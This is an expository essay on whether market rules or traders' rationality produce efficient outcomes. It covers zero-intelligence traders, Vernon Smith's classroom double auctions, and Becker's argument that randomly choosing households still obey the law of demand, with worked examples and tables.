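# Zero-intelligence traders: when market rules, and not rational agents, produce rational outcomes

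## What is a double auction, and what would count as a rational outcome?

A zero-intelligence trader is a computer program that buys or sells in a market by posting prices at random. It does not remember, learn or pursue any aim. The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder made such programs famous with a 1993 article reporting that a market full of them achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, provided that no program could trade at a loss. Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, traces their work to two papers from 1962. In one, Gary Becker argued that demand can fall as prices rise even if shoppers do not choose sensibly. In the other, Vernon Smith reported on markets he ran in classrooms.

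Economists usually explain a market's success by assuming that traders work out what is best for them. If programs that trade at random do about as well, the success may come from the trading rules instead. To judge this, one needs to know the rules and how to measure success.

### How the auction runs

A double auction is a market in which buyers post bids and sellers post asks at the same time, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an ask. It is called "double" because both sides name prices, whereas at an art auction only the buyers do. Stock and commodity exchanges are familiar examples.

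Smith began running experimental double auctions in 1955 and describes the procedure in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). At any moment, any buyer may raise a hand and shout a bid, any seller may shout an ask, and anyone on the other side may accept. Acceptance makes a binding contract, and the two traders drop out until the next trading period. A period lasts five to ten minutes. When bids and asks stop leading to contracts, the market closes after one or two calls for final offers. Then it reopens, and everyone wants to trade again. Most double auctions also have a priority rule, under which only the highest current bid and the lowest current ask count.

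In a double auction, buyers and sellers trade one pair at a time, often at different prices, and nobody sets the price. In the model of the nineteenth-century economist Léon Walras, by contrast, people trade only after somebody has called out prices until the amounts that people would buy and sell are equal.

### Values and costs on cards

An observer cannot tell how well an ordinary market has done, because nobody knows what the goods were worth to the buyers. Smith solved this problem by assigning the values himself. He gave each buyer a card with a private number, the most that one unit of a fictitious good was worth to that buyer. The buyer was to count the difference between this number and the price paid as profit. Each seller received a card with the lowest price that seller could accept. Economists call these numbers induced values and induced costs.

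Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, states the idea in general form. The experimenter promises a buyer a sum of money R(q) for q units, with each further unit adding less than the one before. At a price p, the buyer earns R(q) − pq. A buyer who prefers more money to less keeps buying until the next unit adds exactly what it costs, so that R′(q) = p. Since the experimenter chose R, the experimenter knows in advance how much such a buyer would want at every price.

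The method is less artificial than it may look. Smith points out that a share certificate also has value only because its holder can claim earnings and assets. He warns, though, that subjects may find trading tiresome, which is why experimenters often pay a small commission on each trade (five cents in two of his own markets). Subjects may also care how much the others earn, which is one reason for keeping the cards private.

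Sorting the buyers' values from highest to lowest gives the market's demand curve, a staircase going down, and sorting the sellers' costs from lowest to highest gives the supply curve, a staircase going up.

These staircases can be read in two ways. The calculation with R(q) treats demand as the amount that a profit-maximizing buyer *would* purchase at a price. Smith was more careful in his 1962 paper. If one buyer's card reads $3.25 and the next highest reads $3.00, he wrote, then at $3.00 the quantity demanded "cannot exceed" two units, and he stressed that he did not mean "is" two units. On this reading, the staircases only show which trades can happen without anyone losing money, and they don't assume that anyone is trying to make a profit.

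### A market with five buyers and five sellers

Tubaro gives a small example, which she credits to the economist Robert Sugden. Buyers value five units at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Sellers can supply five units at costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. For simplicity, let each unit belong to a different person. At a given price, a buyer wants to trade if their value is at least the price, and a seller wants to trade if their cost is at most the price.

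| Price | Units wanted | Units offered |
|---|---|---|
| 9.50 | 1 | 5 |
| 7.50 | 2 | 4 |
| 5.50 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.50 | 4 | 2 |
| 1.50 | 5 | 1 |

The competitive equilibrium of this market is three units traded at a price from 5 to 6, because supply equals demand at any price in that range. At 6.50 the buyer with value 6 will not buy, which leaves three sellers and two buyers. At 4.50 the seller with cost 5 will not sell, which leaves three buyers and two sellers.

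A buyer with value v who pays p gains v − p, and a seller with cost c gains p − c. Together they gain v − c, so the price affects only how they split it. In equilibrium, buyers get the units they value at 10, 8 and 6, and sellers supply the units that cost them 5, 3 and 1, so the total gain is 24 − 9 = 15. No other set of trades yields more. Allocative efficiency is the total gain actually made as a share of this maximum, so it is 100 percent in equilibrium.

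Units that trade in equilibrium are called intramarginal. Here they are the buyers' units with values of 10, 8 and 6 and the sellers' units with costs of 5, 3 and 1. The remaining units, with buyer values of 4 and 2 and seller costs of 7 and 9, are called extramarginal.

Suppose instead that the buyers with values 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 trade with the sellers with costs 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, respectively, each pair at a price between the buyer's value and the seller's cost. Everyone trades and nobody loses money, but each pair gains only 1, so the total gain is 5 and efficiency is 33 percent.

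Total gains are the values of the units that buyers get minus the costs of the units that sellers give up, so they depend only on which units trade, not on who trades with whom. Trading all five units on each side adds four extramarginal units to the six intramarginal ones. The two extra buyers' values, 4 and 2, add 6 to the total, and the two extra sellers' costs, 7 and 9, subtract 16, which accounts for the other 10.

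| Trades made | Number of trades | Total gains | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with 1, and nothing else | 1 | 9 | 60% |
| 10 with 1, 8 with 3, 6 with 5 | 3 | 15 | 100% |
| 10 with 7, 8 with 5, 6 with 3, 4 with 1 | 4 | 12 | 80% |
| 10 with 9, 8 with 7, 6 with 5, 4 with 3, 2 with 1 | 5 | 5 | 33% |

So a market can fall short in two ways. Good trades may never happen, as in the top row, or extramarginal traders may take the places of intramarginal ones, as in the bottom two. The second failure can be worse, because a single well-chosen trade can produce more surplus than five badly chosen ones.

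This market can do no worse than 33 percent if nobody trades at a loss and trading continues until no willing pair is left. Every remaining seller's cost is then higher than every remaining buyer's value, so adding them to the trades would only lower the total gain. The total gain when everyone trades is 5, so it can't be lower than that before they are added. Smith noticed in 1962 that the minimum could be even lower. In his first experimental market, the supply and demand staircases were mirror images, so the $3.25 buyer could trade with the $3.25 seller, the $3.00 buyer with the $3.00 seller, and so on. Everyone would trade and the total gain would be zero.

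Prices need to be checked separately from efficiency. If the buyer with a value of 10 buys from the seller with a cost of 1 at a price of 9, and the buyer with a value of 8 buys from the seller with a cost of 3 at a price of 4, both trades belong to a fully efficient set, but neither price is near equilibrium. Prices can also average out to equilibrium when efficiency is low. If everyone trades and each pair splits the difference, the prices are 9.50, 7.50, 5.50, 3.50 and 1.50. Their average is 5.50, in the middle of the equilibrium range, but the market loses two thirds of the possible gains. When someone reports that a market "reached equilibrium", it therefore makes sense to ask whether they mean the quantity, the individual prices, their average or the efficiency. Most of the arguments over mindless traders concern efficiency and individual prices.

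### From the outcome back to the trader

The textbook derivation assumes that every buyer and seller picks the quantity that is best for them at the going price, and that the price settles where supply equals demand. Under these assumptions, the intramarginal units trade, the extramarginal ones do not, and the gains from trade are as large as possible. If an actual market turns out to be close to 100 percent efficient, does it follow that its traders were maximizing?

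A good market outcome does not logically imply that the traders reasoned well. In his Nobel lecture, *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics*, Smith (2002) remarks that "A implies B in no sense allows the reverse statement" and asks why economists of all people should confuse necessary with sufficient conditions. He was criticizing the claim that markets require selfishness, but inferring good reasoning from a good outcome is the same kind of error.

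Seeing 100 percent efficiency is still evidence that the traders maximize, but only to the extent that traders who do not maximize would reach it less often. How much we can learn about the traders therefore depends on how well the same market would do with worse ones. We cannot work this out by arithmetic alone for the five buyers and five sellers, since avoiding losses guarantees only 33 percent efficiency. The direct way to find out is to give the same cards to traders who are known not to maximize, which is the purpose of a zero-intelligence program.

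Before anyone wrote a zero-intelligence trader, there was already reason to suspect that markets could produce rational outcomes without rational agents. Smith found that three or four buyers and as many sellers were enough for his markets in a wide range of cases. Each trader needed to know only the value or cost on their own card, and none had to be systematic or economically sophisticated. He calls this a giant victory for the economic theory of markets, but also proof that the theory is incomplete, because it does not explain why such weak conditions suffice. Smith (1994), in *Economics in the Laboratory*, goes further and counts among the findings of experiments that markets do not optimize by anyone's conscious calculation.

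If not from calculation, from where? The example of the five pairs suggests three places to look.

The traders' own reasoning is one thing that could prevent the bad pairing. In that pairing, the buyer with value 10 pays at least 9 and the seller with cost 1 receives at most 2, so each gains at most 1. If those two traded with each other at 5.50, each would gain 4.50. Traders who watched the offers and held out for better ones might well have found each other.

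Another is any constraint on the trader. If no buyer may bid above value and no seller may ask below cost, a buyer who values the good at 2 can never buy from a seller whose cost is 9, a trade that would destroy 7 in surplus. Traders need no cleverness to follow this no-loss constraint, but it isn't enough to ensure a rational outcome, since the bad pairing also satisfies it.

The rules of exchange also affect who gets each unit. Suppose a buyer with value 10 has bid 6, and a buyer with value 2 wants the unit that costs 1. Under the priority rule, the second buyer's bid of 1.50 does not count while the bid of 6 stands, and that buyer cannot bid more than 6 without taking a loss. The unit therefore goes to the buyer who values it more, even if nobody intends that outcome.

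The effects of the market's rules and the traders' behavior are hard to separate in practice. The priority rule shuts out the buyer with value 2 only because the no-loss constraint limits that buyer's bids. It is also unclear whether that constraint belongs to the market or to the trader. Smith's subjects stayed within the values on their cards because he instructed them to, while Gode and Sunder's software blocked bids that would lose money. Tubaro objects that an authority outside the laboratory could enforce such a limit only if it knew everyone's private values, and she concludes that refusing a losing trade is a small piece of rationality on the trader's part. On her view, the random programs are less mindless than their name suggests, whereas treating the constraint as part of the market would make the rules mostly responsible for the outcome.

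The word "environment" causes confusion in these arguments because Smith uses it more narrowly than psychologists do. For Smith, a market's "environment" is the set of private values that defines the gains from trade, its "institution" is the language of bids and asks together with the rules that turn them into contracts, and "behavior" is what people choose to bid or ask given both. Psychologists include everything outside the trader that shapes the result, so the auction is part of the environment too. Smith quotes Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, who use the word in this broader sense when they call a rule of thumb ecologically rational if it suits the structure of its environment. If private haggling between random pairs replaced the double auction, only the institution would change in Smith's terms, because the ten private values would stay the same, but in the broader sense the trader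 would be in a different environment.

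## What did Vernon Smith's market experiments find?

In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin published the results of a classroom market experiment. His students, who were buyers with values or sellers with costs, walked around the room and bargained privately in pairs. When a pair agreed on a price, it was written on the blackboard. The market ended after a single trading period. In such a market, a buyer with value 10 could meet a seller with cost 9 and trade. Chamberlin concluded that competitive theory was inadequate, as *Fast Convergence in the Double Oral Auction* (2015) recounts.

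Smith kept the assigned values and costs but had every bid and ask go to the whole room, whereas Chamberlin's students had mostly heard only the person in front of them. He borrowed this auction from the stock and commodity exchanges because he wanted an institution that would give competitive equilibrium a better chance. He also reopened the market several times with the same cards, so that people could use what they had learned in the period before. He could not imagine a real market approaching equilibrium without some learning of this kind. Years later he wrote that he was "still recovering from the shock of the experimental results".

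Since he changed both things at once, the contrast with Chamberlin cannot show which of them mattered. His own ten markets give some hints.

### Ten classroom markets

Smith divided each class at random into buyers and sellers and told the students to prefer trading at exactly the number on their card to not trading. For each contract he recorded the price, the buyer's value and the seller's cost. Most sessions had time for three to six trading periods. In several of them he then handed out new buyers' cards to raise or lower demand and continued the session.

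Most of the students were in their second or third year of engineering, economics or business, and Smith did not pay them in these ten markets. Since the cards were private, the students could learn about supply and demand only from the offers they heard and from which ones traders accepted.

The cards gave Smith a predicted price, where the two staircases cross. To see how near the actual prices came, he computed for each period

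α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀,

where P₀ is the predicted price and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the contract prices around P₀, not around their own average. If P₀ is $2.00, an α of 5 means that prices typically missed by about 10 cents. Because α counts misses from the prediction, it stays high when everybody agrees on the wrong price.

| Test | What was special about it | Predicted price | Average price, first and last period | α, first and last period |
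|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supply and demand mirror each other | 2.00 | 1.80, 2.03 | 11.8, 3.5 |
| 5A | Graduate students of economic theory | 3.125 | 3.12, 3.12 | 2.0, 0.6 |
| 6A | Every seller's cost far below the predicted price | 10.75 | 5.29, 10.90 | 53.8, 9.4 |
| 4A | Every seller has the same cost | 3.10 | 3.53, 3.32 | 19.1, 7.6 |
| 8A | Only sellers may name prices | 2.25 | 2.50, 2.12 | 19.0, 7.0 |

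Test 1 is the market in which everyone could have traded for a total gain of zero. Over its five periods, the typical gap between contract prices and the equilibrium price shrank from about 24 cents to 7. Each period included five extramarginal buyers and five extramarginal sellers, who should have stayed out of trading. Only one of each made a contract in the whole session, both in period 4.

Smith did not compute efficiency in 1962, but it can be calculated from his records for the last two periods. The buyers' and sellers' cards each ran from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, so the largest possible total gain was $7.50. In period 4 all the intramarginal traders made contracts, as did one extra buyer and one extra seller. Every price in the session was between $1.70 and $2.25, so the extra buyer must have held the $1.75 card and the extra seller the $2.25 card. Their trading reduced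 the total gain by 50 cents, which made efficiency 93 percent. In period 5 it was 100 percent.

Test 6A shows how much the repetition mattered. Every seller had a cost of $4.00, and there were only twelve units for seventeen buyers. In the first period the average price was about half the predicted one, and three extramarginal buyers got units. The average then rose to $7.17, $9.06 and finally $10.90, and by the fourth period no extramarginal buyer got a unit. If Smith had stopped after one period, as Chamberlin did, the test would have looked like a clear failure of competitive theory. Smith explained a similar climb in test 7 by saying that sellers with low costs sold early at prices that looked very profitable, heard later sellers get much more, and bargained harder the next time.

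Better-trained traders may also reach equilibrium sooner. The graduate students in test 5A accepted no offer until the bidding was close to equilibrium, and their α in the first period was already lower than most of the other groups ever reached. But this was only one group, and its prices overshot when Smith raised demand. They averaged 3.68 against a new prediction of 3.45, and two sellers whose costs were too high to trade at either the old or the new equilibrium made sales. In the next period the average fell to 3.52.

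In test 4, all the sellers had the same cost, $3.10, which was also the predicted price, so none of them would earn anything at equilibrium. They held out for more, and the average price stayed about 20 cents above the prediction. This gap accounts for most of the α of 7.6 in the last period, since the prices were close together. Lowering demand did not bring prices down. Smith suspected that they stayed high because the profits were imaginary, which gave students little reason to close a deal worth zero. When he ran the design again with real money, every trade in the third period was at exactly $3.10, so a payment of five cents was apparently enough to close the gap.

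In test 8 Smith changed the rules. For four periods only sellers could name prices, roughly as in a shop, and buyers could only accept or refuse. In the first period the five buyers with the highest values paid between $2.69 and $2.80. The remaining sellers then undercut one another, and the last three units sold for $2.35, $2.00 and $2.00. After that, the buyers who had overpaid refused high offers, and prices stayed below the predicted $2.25. The spread fell to 2.9 percent in period 2, then rose to 7.4 and 7.0 percent. When Smith let buyers bid again, average prices moved to $2.23 and $2.29, but the spread hardly narrowed. He tentatively concluded that one-sided quoting weakens the pull towards equilibrium and favors the silent side, which reveals less about how eager it is to trade. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from a single group.

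### What moves the price?

Smith also wanted to know what pushes prices towards equilibrium. The standard answer, which goes back to Walras, is excess demand. If buyers want more units than sellers offer at the current price, the price rises, and the larger the gap, the faster it rises.

Smith's rival explanation uses a quantity he called virtual rent. This is the total gain that buyers and sellers would make if everyone who wanted to trade at a given price could do so. Away from equilibrium it is more than the market can deliver, because some of these people will find no partner. If D(p) and S(p) are the quantities demanded and supplied at price p, the virtual rent at price P is

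R(P) = ∫ D(p) dp from P upwards + ∫ S(p) dp from 0 to P.

The slope of virtual rent, R(P), is the excess supply, S(P) − D(P), which is zero where supply equals demand. Virtual rent is therefore lowest at the equilibrium price. Excess rent is how far R(P) lies above this minimum, and Smith hypothesized that the price returns to equilibrium at a speed proportional to excess rent.

The market with five buyers and five sellers shows the difference.

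| Price | Excess supply | Virtual rent | Excess rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.50 | 4 | 23 | 8 |
| 7.50 | 2 | 17 | 2 |
| 5.50 | 0 | 15 | 0 |

The price should fall twice as fast from 9.50 as from 7.50 if Walras was right, and four times as fast if Smith was right.

For each market Smith regressed the change from one contract price to the next on excess demand, and then separately on excess rent, removing each pair from the staircases once it had traded. Both explanations fit the data, with significant coefficients in all of the ten main markets except test 8. A price already at equilibrium should not move, so he judged the better equation to be the one that predicted a change closest to zero there. In test 4A the excess-demand equation predicted a rise of 76 cents per contract at the equilibrium price, against about 15 cents for excess rent. In test 1 the two were practically tied, at 2.6 and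 2.8 cents. Over fifteen runs, including the sessions with changed cards or rules, a rank test favored excess rent at the 2 percent level, and Smith judged the evidence "sharply in favor" of it.

This victory is weaker than it sounds, because passing the significance test, as both hypotheses did, is little evidence for either. If prices merely scatter at random around a fixed level, a high price will usually precede a fall and a low price a rise, so anything that grows with the distance from that level will "predict" the next change. Smith's appendix also casts doubt on a constant speed of adjustment. When he fitted the excess-rent equation to test 6A period by period, its coefficient went from 0.10 to 0.22, then 0.03, then 0.39. He attributed this to learning, which neither hypothesis includes. Charles Plott, a Caltech economist who ran many experimental markets, later wrote that convergence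 is well known but that "the equilibration process is not understood" (quoted in *Efficient allocations in double auction markets*, 2020).

### Does the result replicate?

The convergence has held up in later experiments. For *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2020) gathered around 20,000 observations from 2,000 classroom experiments. These covered the double auction and a bargaining game in which one player proposes a split and the other may refuse it. The double-auction results were highly reproducible, with both prices and quantities close to the predictions. A trader's gain was also correlated with when that trader made a deal, and successive price changes were correlated with each other. Both patterns are useful for testing theories of how prices move.

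The students traded on a classroom app called MobLab and earned no money, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Supply and Demand Model Predicts Behavior in Thousands of Experiments* (2020). Smith's test 4 suggests that the lack of payment matters mainly for deals that are worth almost nothing to one side. The blog post also concludes that "the market is intelligent even when the traders are not". The replication supports the claim that the market is intelligent, but it cannot show that this holds when the traders are not, since nobody varied how well the students reasoned.

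Ikica and colleagues repeated Smith's design in a laboratory. *An 'Inverse' Experimental Framework to Estimate Market Efficiency* (2026) reports that they ran 104 markets, usually of ten rounds each, with at most ten buyers and ten sellers who knew neither the size of the market nor the spread of values. They varied how much the traders could see. Pennanen (2026), in *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets*, summarizes their finding as convergence driven by centralized clearing rather than centralized price information. Smith had said his result required all bids, offers and transactions to be public. If Ikica and colleagues are right, bringing all offers together in one place matters more than letting everyone study the prices.

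### Markets where one side takes everything

In 1965 Smith ran a harder test. He gave all the buyers the same value and all the sellers the same lower cost, and he included more sellers than buyers, for example 16 sellers and 11 buyers. Five sellers would then be unable to sell, and any seller would rather undercut a rival than be left without a sale. The only equilibrium price was the sellers' cost, at which the buyers would get all the gains from trade and a seller would get only a five-cent commission.

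Any group that refuses losses and keeps trading until no willing pair is left will reach 100 percent efficiency in this market, because each of the eleven trades produces the same total gain whatever its price. Reaching the equilibrium price is harder, because every price between cost and value is acceptable to both sides. Smith's prices still went to the edge of that range. In six later sessions by Smith and Arlington Williams, with only four experienced buyers and four experienced sellers, prices reached equilibrium within five periods every time.

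Full information seemed to hinder convergence, even though textbook accounts of competition often assume that traders know supply and demand. When Smith told the traders everyone's values and costs in four early sessions, prices no longer converged reliably. Sellers who could see that buyers were about to take all the gains from trade held out for more, and buyers gave in, perhaps out of fairness or for fear of missing a deal.

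Kimbrough and Smyth looked at this again in *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* (2018). Four buyers valued each unit at $17.70, four sellers had a cost of $15.40 per unit, and every trader earned an extra 25 cents per unit traded. All the traders knew this. In one version the buyers wanted 16 units and the sellers had 11, so the predicted price was the buyers' value. In another the quantities were reversed, so the predicted price was the sellers' cost.

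They then made a small change that gave individual traders market power, the ability to gain by holding back. When buyers want 16 units and 11 are on offer, no single buyer can remove the shortage, since each wants only four. When 15 are on offer, a buyer who asks for two units instead of four turns a shortage of one into a surplus of one, and the competitive price drops from $17.70 to $15.40. That buyer would earn $5.10 on two units, up from $1.00 on four at the old price.

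| Market | Cards | Predicted price | Average price, period 5 | Efficiency, all periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units too few | Public | 17.70 | 17.76 | 99% |
| 1 unit too few | Public | 17.70 | 16.80 | 91% |
| 1 unit too few | Private | 17.70 | 15.90 | 90% |
| 5 units too many | Public | 15.40 | 15.44 | 89% |
| 1 unit too many | Public | 15.40 | 15.61 | 91% |

When nobody had market power, prices converged to equilibrium even with full information. With market power, prices stayed away from equilibrium whether the cards were public or private. When buyers had market power, only 5 of 274 trades took place at or above the predicted price with public cards, and none of 269 did with private cards. Market power affected efficiency less consistently, lowering it by about seven points when units were scarce. When there were too many units, efficiency was about 90 percent with or without market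 power.

Each row of the table rests on four sessions. If buyers moved the price by holding back, those who held back most should have been in the sessions with the lowest prices. Kimbrough and Smyth did find people who traded far fewer units than expected, but the sessions with those people showed no larger price deviations than the others. So market power made the difference between the treatments, but the traders did not visibly use it as theory predicts. Kimbrough and Smyth's markets also differed from Smith's early ones in the number of people, the units per person and the size of the commission, so it is still unclear why his fully informed traders did worse.

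### A theory at last?

These results are awkward for theorists. The usual proofs assume many traders who take the price as given, but Smith's markets had only a few traders, who set the prices themselves. Unlike the people in Walras's model, they also constantly traded at prices away from equilibrium. Each contract removed two people from the supply and demand curves, which changed the market for the rest. Traders saw a contract price only after the chance to trade at it had gone.

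Most models got around this by assuming that traders bid in a particular way, such as by playing equilibrium strategies or following rules based on past prices. Pennanen objects that convergence in these models comes from the traders' sophistication. He sees Gode and Sunder's random bidders as a sign that the market institution contributes much to the outcome. But their result came from a simulation, covered only single units and, he adds, did not address prices.

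In his own model, traders hold goods and cash and always bid their indifference price, which is the most cash they could pay for a given bundle of goods without ending up worse off, like the number on a buyer's card. They can bid this way without knowing anything about each other. The auction matches the most generous offers, the traders swap goods and cash, and their new holdings determine their indifference prices for the next round.

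The proof rests on the surplus in each round, which is the difference between what traders offered to pay and what they actually paid.

1. No trader ever pays more than the indifference price, so nobody's position gets worse from one round to the next.
2. Any surplus stays with the traders as extra cash, and extra cash makes them better off by at least some minimum amount per unit.
3. The total stock of goods and cash is fixed, so there is a limit to how well off they can become. The surpluses of all the rounds together must therefore stay below some fixed sum.
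4. The surplus never grows from one round to the next. After t rounds it can be at most γ/t, for some constant γ, and so it shrinks to zero.

When no surplus is left, the auction clears without trade, and no reallocation could help one trader without hurting another. Pennanen proves that the prices then support a competitive equilibrium, under some further conditions on preferences. In a simulation with 100 traders and five assets, the surplus fell from 38.7 in the first round to 2.1 in the fourth and 0.002 in the seventeenth.

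The theorem has limits, some of which Pennanen states himself. It covers only cluster points, the combinations of prices and holdings to which the sequence keeps returning arbitrarily closely, so it does not guarantee that prices settle on one value. Real traders shade their bids, and real exchanges match orders one by one. The equilibrium is also one "with transfers", meaning it is competitive for the holdings people end up with. Someone who overpays early on is poorer afterwards, so the final price may differ from the one the original holdings would imply.

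Pennanen presents the result as, to his knowledge, the first theoretical explanation of the price convergence seen in laboratories. That claim is too strong for Smith's markets. Smith renewed everyone's wants and goods at the start of each period, so holdings did not carry over. If his students had bid exactly what was on their cards in an auction that cleared all at once, prices in test 6A would have been near $10.75 in the first period. Instead, prices started at half that and took four periods to reach it, with the same cards throughout, because the sellers learned to ask for more.

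## Why would consumers who choose at random still buy less when a price rises?

Gary Becker's argument does not depend on such learning. It concerns the law of demand, the rule that people buy less of a good when its price rises. Textbooks derive this law from households that choose the best combination of goods they can afford. In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Becker derived it from households that do not choose this way.

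Becker wanted to reconcile the evidence for the law of demand with critics' objection that real households do not maximize anything. Economists had estimated demand curves for many goods and had nearly always found that they slope down, as the theory predicts. Some critics described households as impulsive, others as creatures of habit. Becker modeled each kind and argued that a market made up of either would tend to obey the law of demand.

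### Households that pick at random

Suppose a household spends its income of 100 on food and everything else, each at a price of 1 per unit. It can buy any combination that adds up to 100, and these combinations form its budget line. Becker's impulsive household picks a point on the line at random, with every point equally likely. One household may buy 3 units of food and another 97, but the average over many households will be close to 50.

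Now the price of food doubles to 2. An income of 100 buys at most 50 units of food, so the random picks spread evenly between 0 and 50, and the average drops to 25.

A household that spends a share s of its income I on a good with price p buys sI/p units. Average purchases over many households with the same income are also sI/p, where s is now the mean share. In Becker's case the mean share is one half. Peck (2004), in *Teaching the Law of Downward Sloping Demand and Irrational Behavior*, compares the random choice to throwing a dart at the budget line and shows that the dart need not be equally likely to land at every point. The formula holds for any distribution of shares that does not change with prices or income. A household that maximized a Cobb-Douglas utility function, a standard textbook description of tastes, would buy exactly this average amount.

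The doubled price also makes everyone poorer, but average food purchases would fall even without this effect. Economists remove it by compensating households, raising their income until they can just afford the old average bundle. Fifty units of food and fifty of everything else now cost 150. With that income a household can buy up to 75 units of food, and the average is 37.5, still well below 50. In general, if the price rises by a factor k and s is the mean share of income spent on food, the compensated average is (1 − s + sk)/k times the old average. This factor is below 1 whenever the price has risen and s is less than 1.

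Becker also considered wasteful households, which let some of their money or food go unused. They choose at random from all the combinations they can afford, including those below the budget line. These combinations form a triangle, and the households' average choice is its center of gravity, where the amount of food is a third of the most they could afford.

### Households that will not change

An inert household keeps buying what it bought before for as long as it can afford to. Suppose such households start out evenly spread along the old budget line and are compensated for the doubled price as before. A household that used to buy x units of food and 100 − x of everything else now needs 100 + x to buy the same basket. With 150 to spend, it can still do so if x is at most 50. The households that have to change what they buy are therefore exactly those that used to buy more food than average.

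If these households now pick a random point on the new line, they average 37.5 units. The others still average 25, so the market average is 31.25.

| Behavior | Price 1, income 100 | Price 2, income 100 | Price 2, income 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random point on the budget line | 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Random point anywhere affordable | 33.3 | 16.7 | 25 |
| Inert, random if forced to change | 50 | 25 | 31.25 |

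When households are compensated for a rise in the price of food, those that keep their old basket whenever they can afford it cut back on food more than those that choose at random. This is because the habitual households that bought little food keep their old basket, whereas choosing again at random would, on average, lead them to buy more. Without compensation, no household that bought any food can afford its old basket, so all of them must choose again at random and the two types behave alike.

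If the price doubles, the heavy eaters' average cannot rise however they adjust, because they used to average 75 units and 75 is now the most that anyone can buy. After a smaller price rise, their average could in principle go up. If food goes up by 10 percent and income rises to 105, for example, they can buy up to 95 units each. Becker thought a fall was likely for a wide range of habits but did not claim that it was certain.

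For this 10 percent case, he assumed that the heavy eaters move, on average, to the middle of the new line, and he reported a 30 percent fall in their purchases. The figure is slightly too high because he calculated the new middle from the old income. With the new income of 105, the fall is 27 percent, still about six times the fall among impulsive households.

Real households presumably fall between the two extremes. Becker suggested a mixed model in which each choice depends partly on the last one and partly on chance. He argued that since the demand curves of both extremes tend to slope down, the curve of any mixture will too.

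### What the argument needs

Consumers who choose at random will buy less when a price rises only if a budget limits what they can buy and the higher price tightens that limit. In *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, Langlois (2009) cites a study of 2,100 Philippine households in which owning a mobile phone was associated with a 20 percent drop in monthly tobacco use. The study's explanation was that phone bills took money that would have gone to tobacco. If so, the budget alone changed what people smoked. One of Langlois's readers objected that the kind of person who buys a phone may also be the kind who gives up smoking.

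Many costs do not shrink a person's budget. Marcus Shera, writing for Econlib, describes a pedestrian with five dollars in his wallet who meets a mugger. A pedestrian who thinks ahead hands over the money because he expects the mugger to shoot otherwise. One who decides at random keeps walking as often as he would on an empty street. The threat makes the consequences of walking on much worse, but he can still do it. Becker later became famous for applying economics to subjects outside markets, such as crime and the family, where his own 1962 argument often does not apply.

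The market must also contain many households that choose independently. When the price doubles without compensation, a single random household has a one in four chance of buying more food than before, and with compensation the chance is three in eight. Of the 14 consumers Peck lists from his simulation, four bought less when the price fell from 2 to 1, and eight responded the wrong way to at least one of two price changes. Yet the whole simulated group bought an average of 42.6 units at a price of 1, 22.7 at a price of 2 and 14.5 at a price of 4.

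The number of households needed for total purchases to fall reliably depends on the size of the price change. After a compensated doubling of the price of food, ten households choosing at random will together buy more food than before about one time in seven. A hundred households will do so less than one time in a thousand. But if all hundred followed the same fad, their total purchases would be as erratic as one household's.

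Lastly, the mean share s must grow by a smaller factor than the price p, or purchases, sI/p, will not fall. Suppose households at first spend an average of 40 percent of an income of 100 on watches that cost 1 each, so they buy 40. If the price doubles and this makes watches so fashionable that the mean share rises to 90 percent, they buy 45. This can't happen with Becker's random households, because they pick their shares at random, whatever the price.

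### Can variety replace randomness?

Economists later asked whether differences between households could make demand fall when a price rises, as random choice does in Becker's model. Werner Hildenbrand gave one answer in *On the Law of Demand* (1983). He kept the assumption that each household chooses consistently, but this alone does not guarantee that market demand falls when a price rises. A price rise makes households poorer, and poorer people buy more of some goods, such as cheap staple foods. In theory, this effect can be strong enough that total purchases of a good rise with its price.

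Let x(y) be the purchases of a household with income y. A small price rise makes this household poorer in proportion to x(y), so loss of income changes its purchases by −x(y)x′(y) for each unit of price increase. If f(y) is the density of households at income y, and Y is the highest income, the average of x(y)x′(y) is

∫ x x′ f dy = ½ x(Y)² f(Y) − ½ ∫ x² f′ dy.

If the number of households never rises with income, f′ is never positive and the whole expression cannot be negative. The loss of income then lowers purchases on average, even if some households buy more. Actual income distributions usually violate this condition at low incomes, where the number of households rises with income.

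In Jean-Michel Grandmont's (1992) model, households need not maximize anything, but they must differ widely in how they respond to prices. If they differ enough, the mean share of income they spend on each good hardly changes with prices, so the formula sI/p approximately holds. Becker assumed a stable mean share, whereas Grandmont derived it from the differences among households. The law of demand can therefore hold even if no household chooses rationally or at random.

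### Who changes the price?

Becker compared his households to molecules, whose erratic movements add up to the smooth motion of a large body. Israel Kirzner replied in the same journal in August 1962. He was an economist of the Austrian school, which puts people's purposes and plans at the center of economics. He wrote that if molecules had purposes, "no physicist would dare ignore the information" in that fact (quoted in Liberty Matters, *Austrian versus Chicago Formalism*, 2018).

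Kirzner's main objection, according to Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, was that nothing in the model would change the price. He accepted that random and inert households would respond to a changed price as Becker said. Suppose a thousand random households face a price of 1 and want 50,000 units of food, while the shops have 30,000. The formula shows that the food would just suffice at a price of about 1.67, but it doesn't show how the price gets there. Kirzner thought that people whose plans fail have to notice this and make better plans. For example, disappointed buyers offer more, or sellers see the empty shelves and charge more. Random and inert households would not revise their plans in this way.

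Becker's account of firms, like his account of consumers, describes how they respond to a price that already exists. He argued that even an irrational firm must eventually stay within the range of outputs that at least break even, because endless losses would use up everything it owns. A higher price widens that range. As Langlois puts Kirzner's point, Becker's buyers take prices that somebody else sets, presumably firms that notice changes and respond to them rationally.

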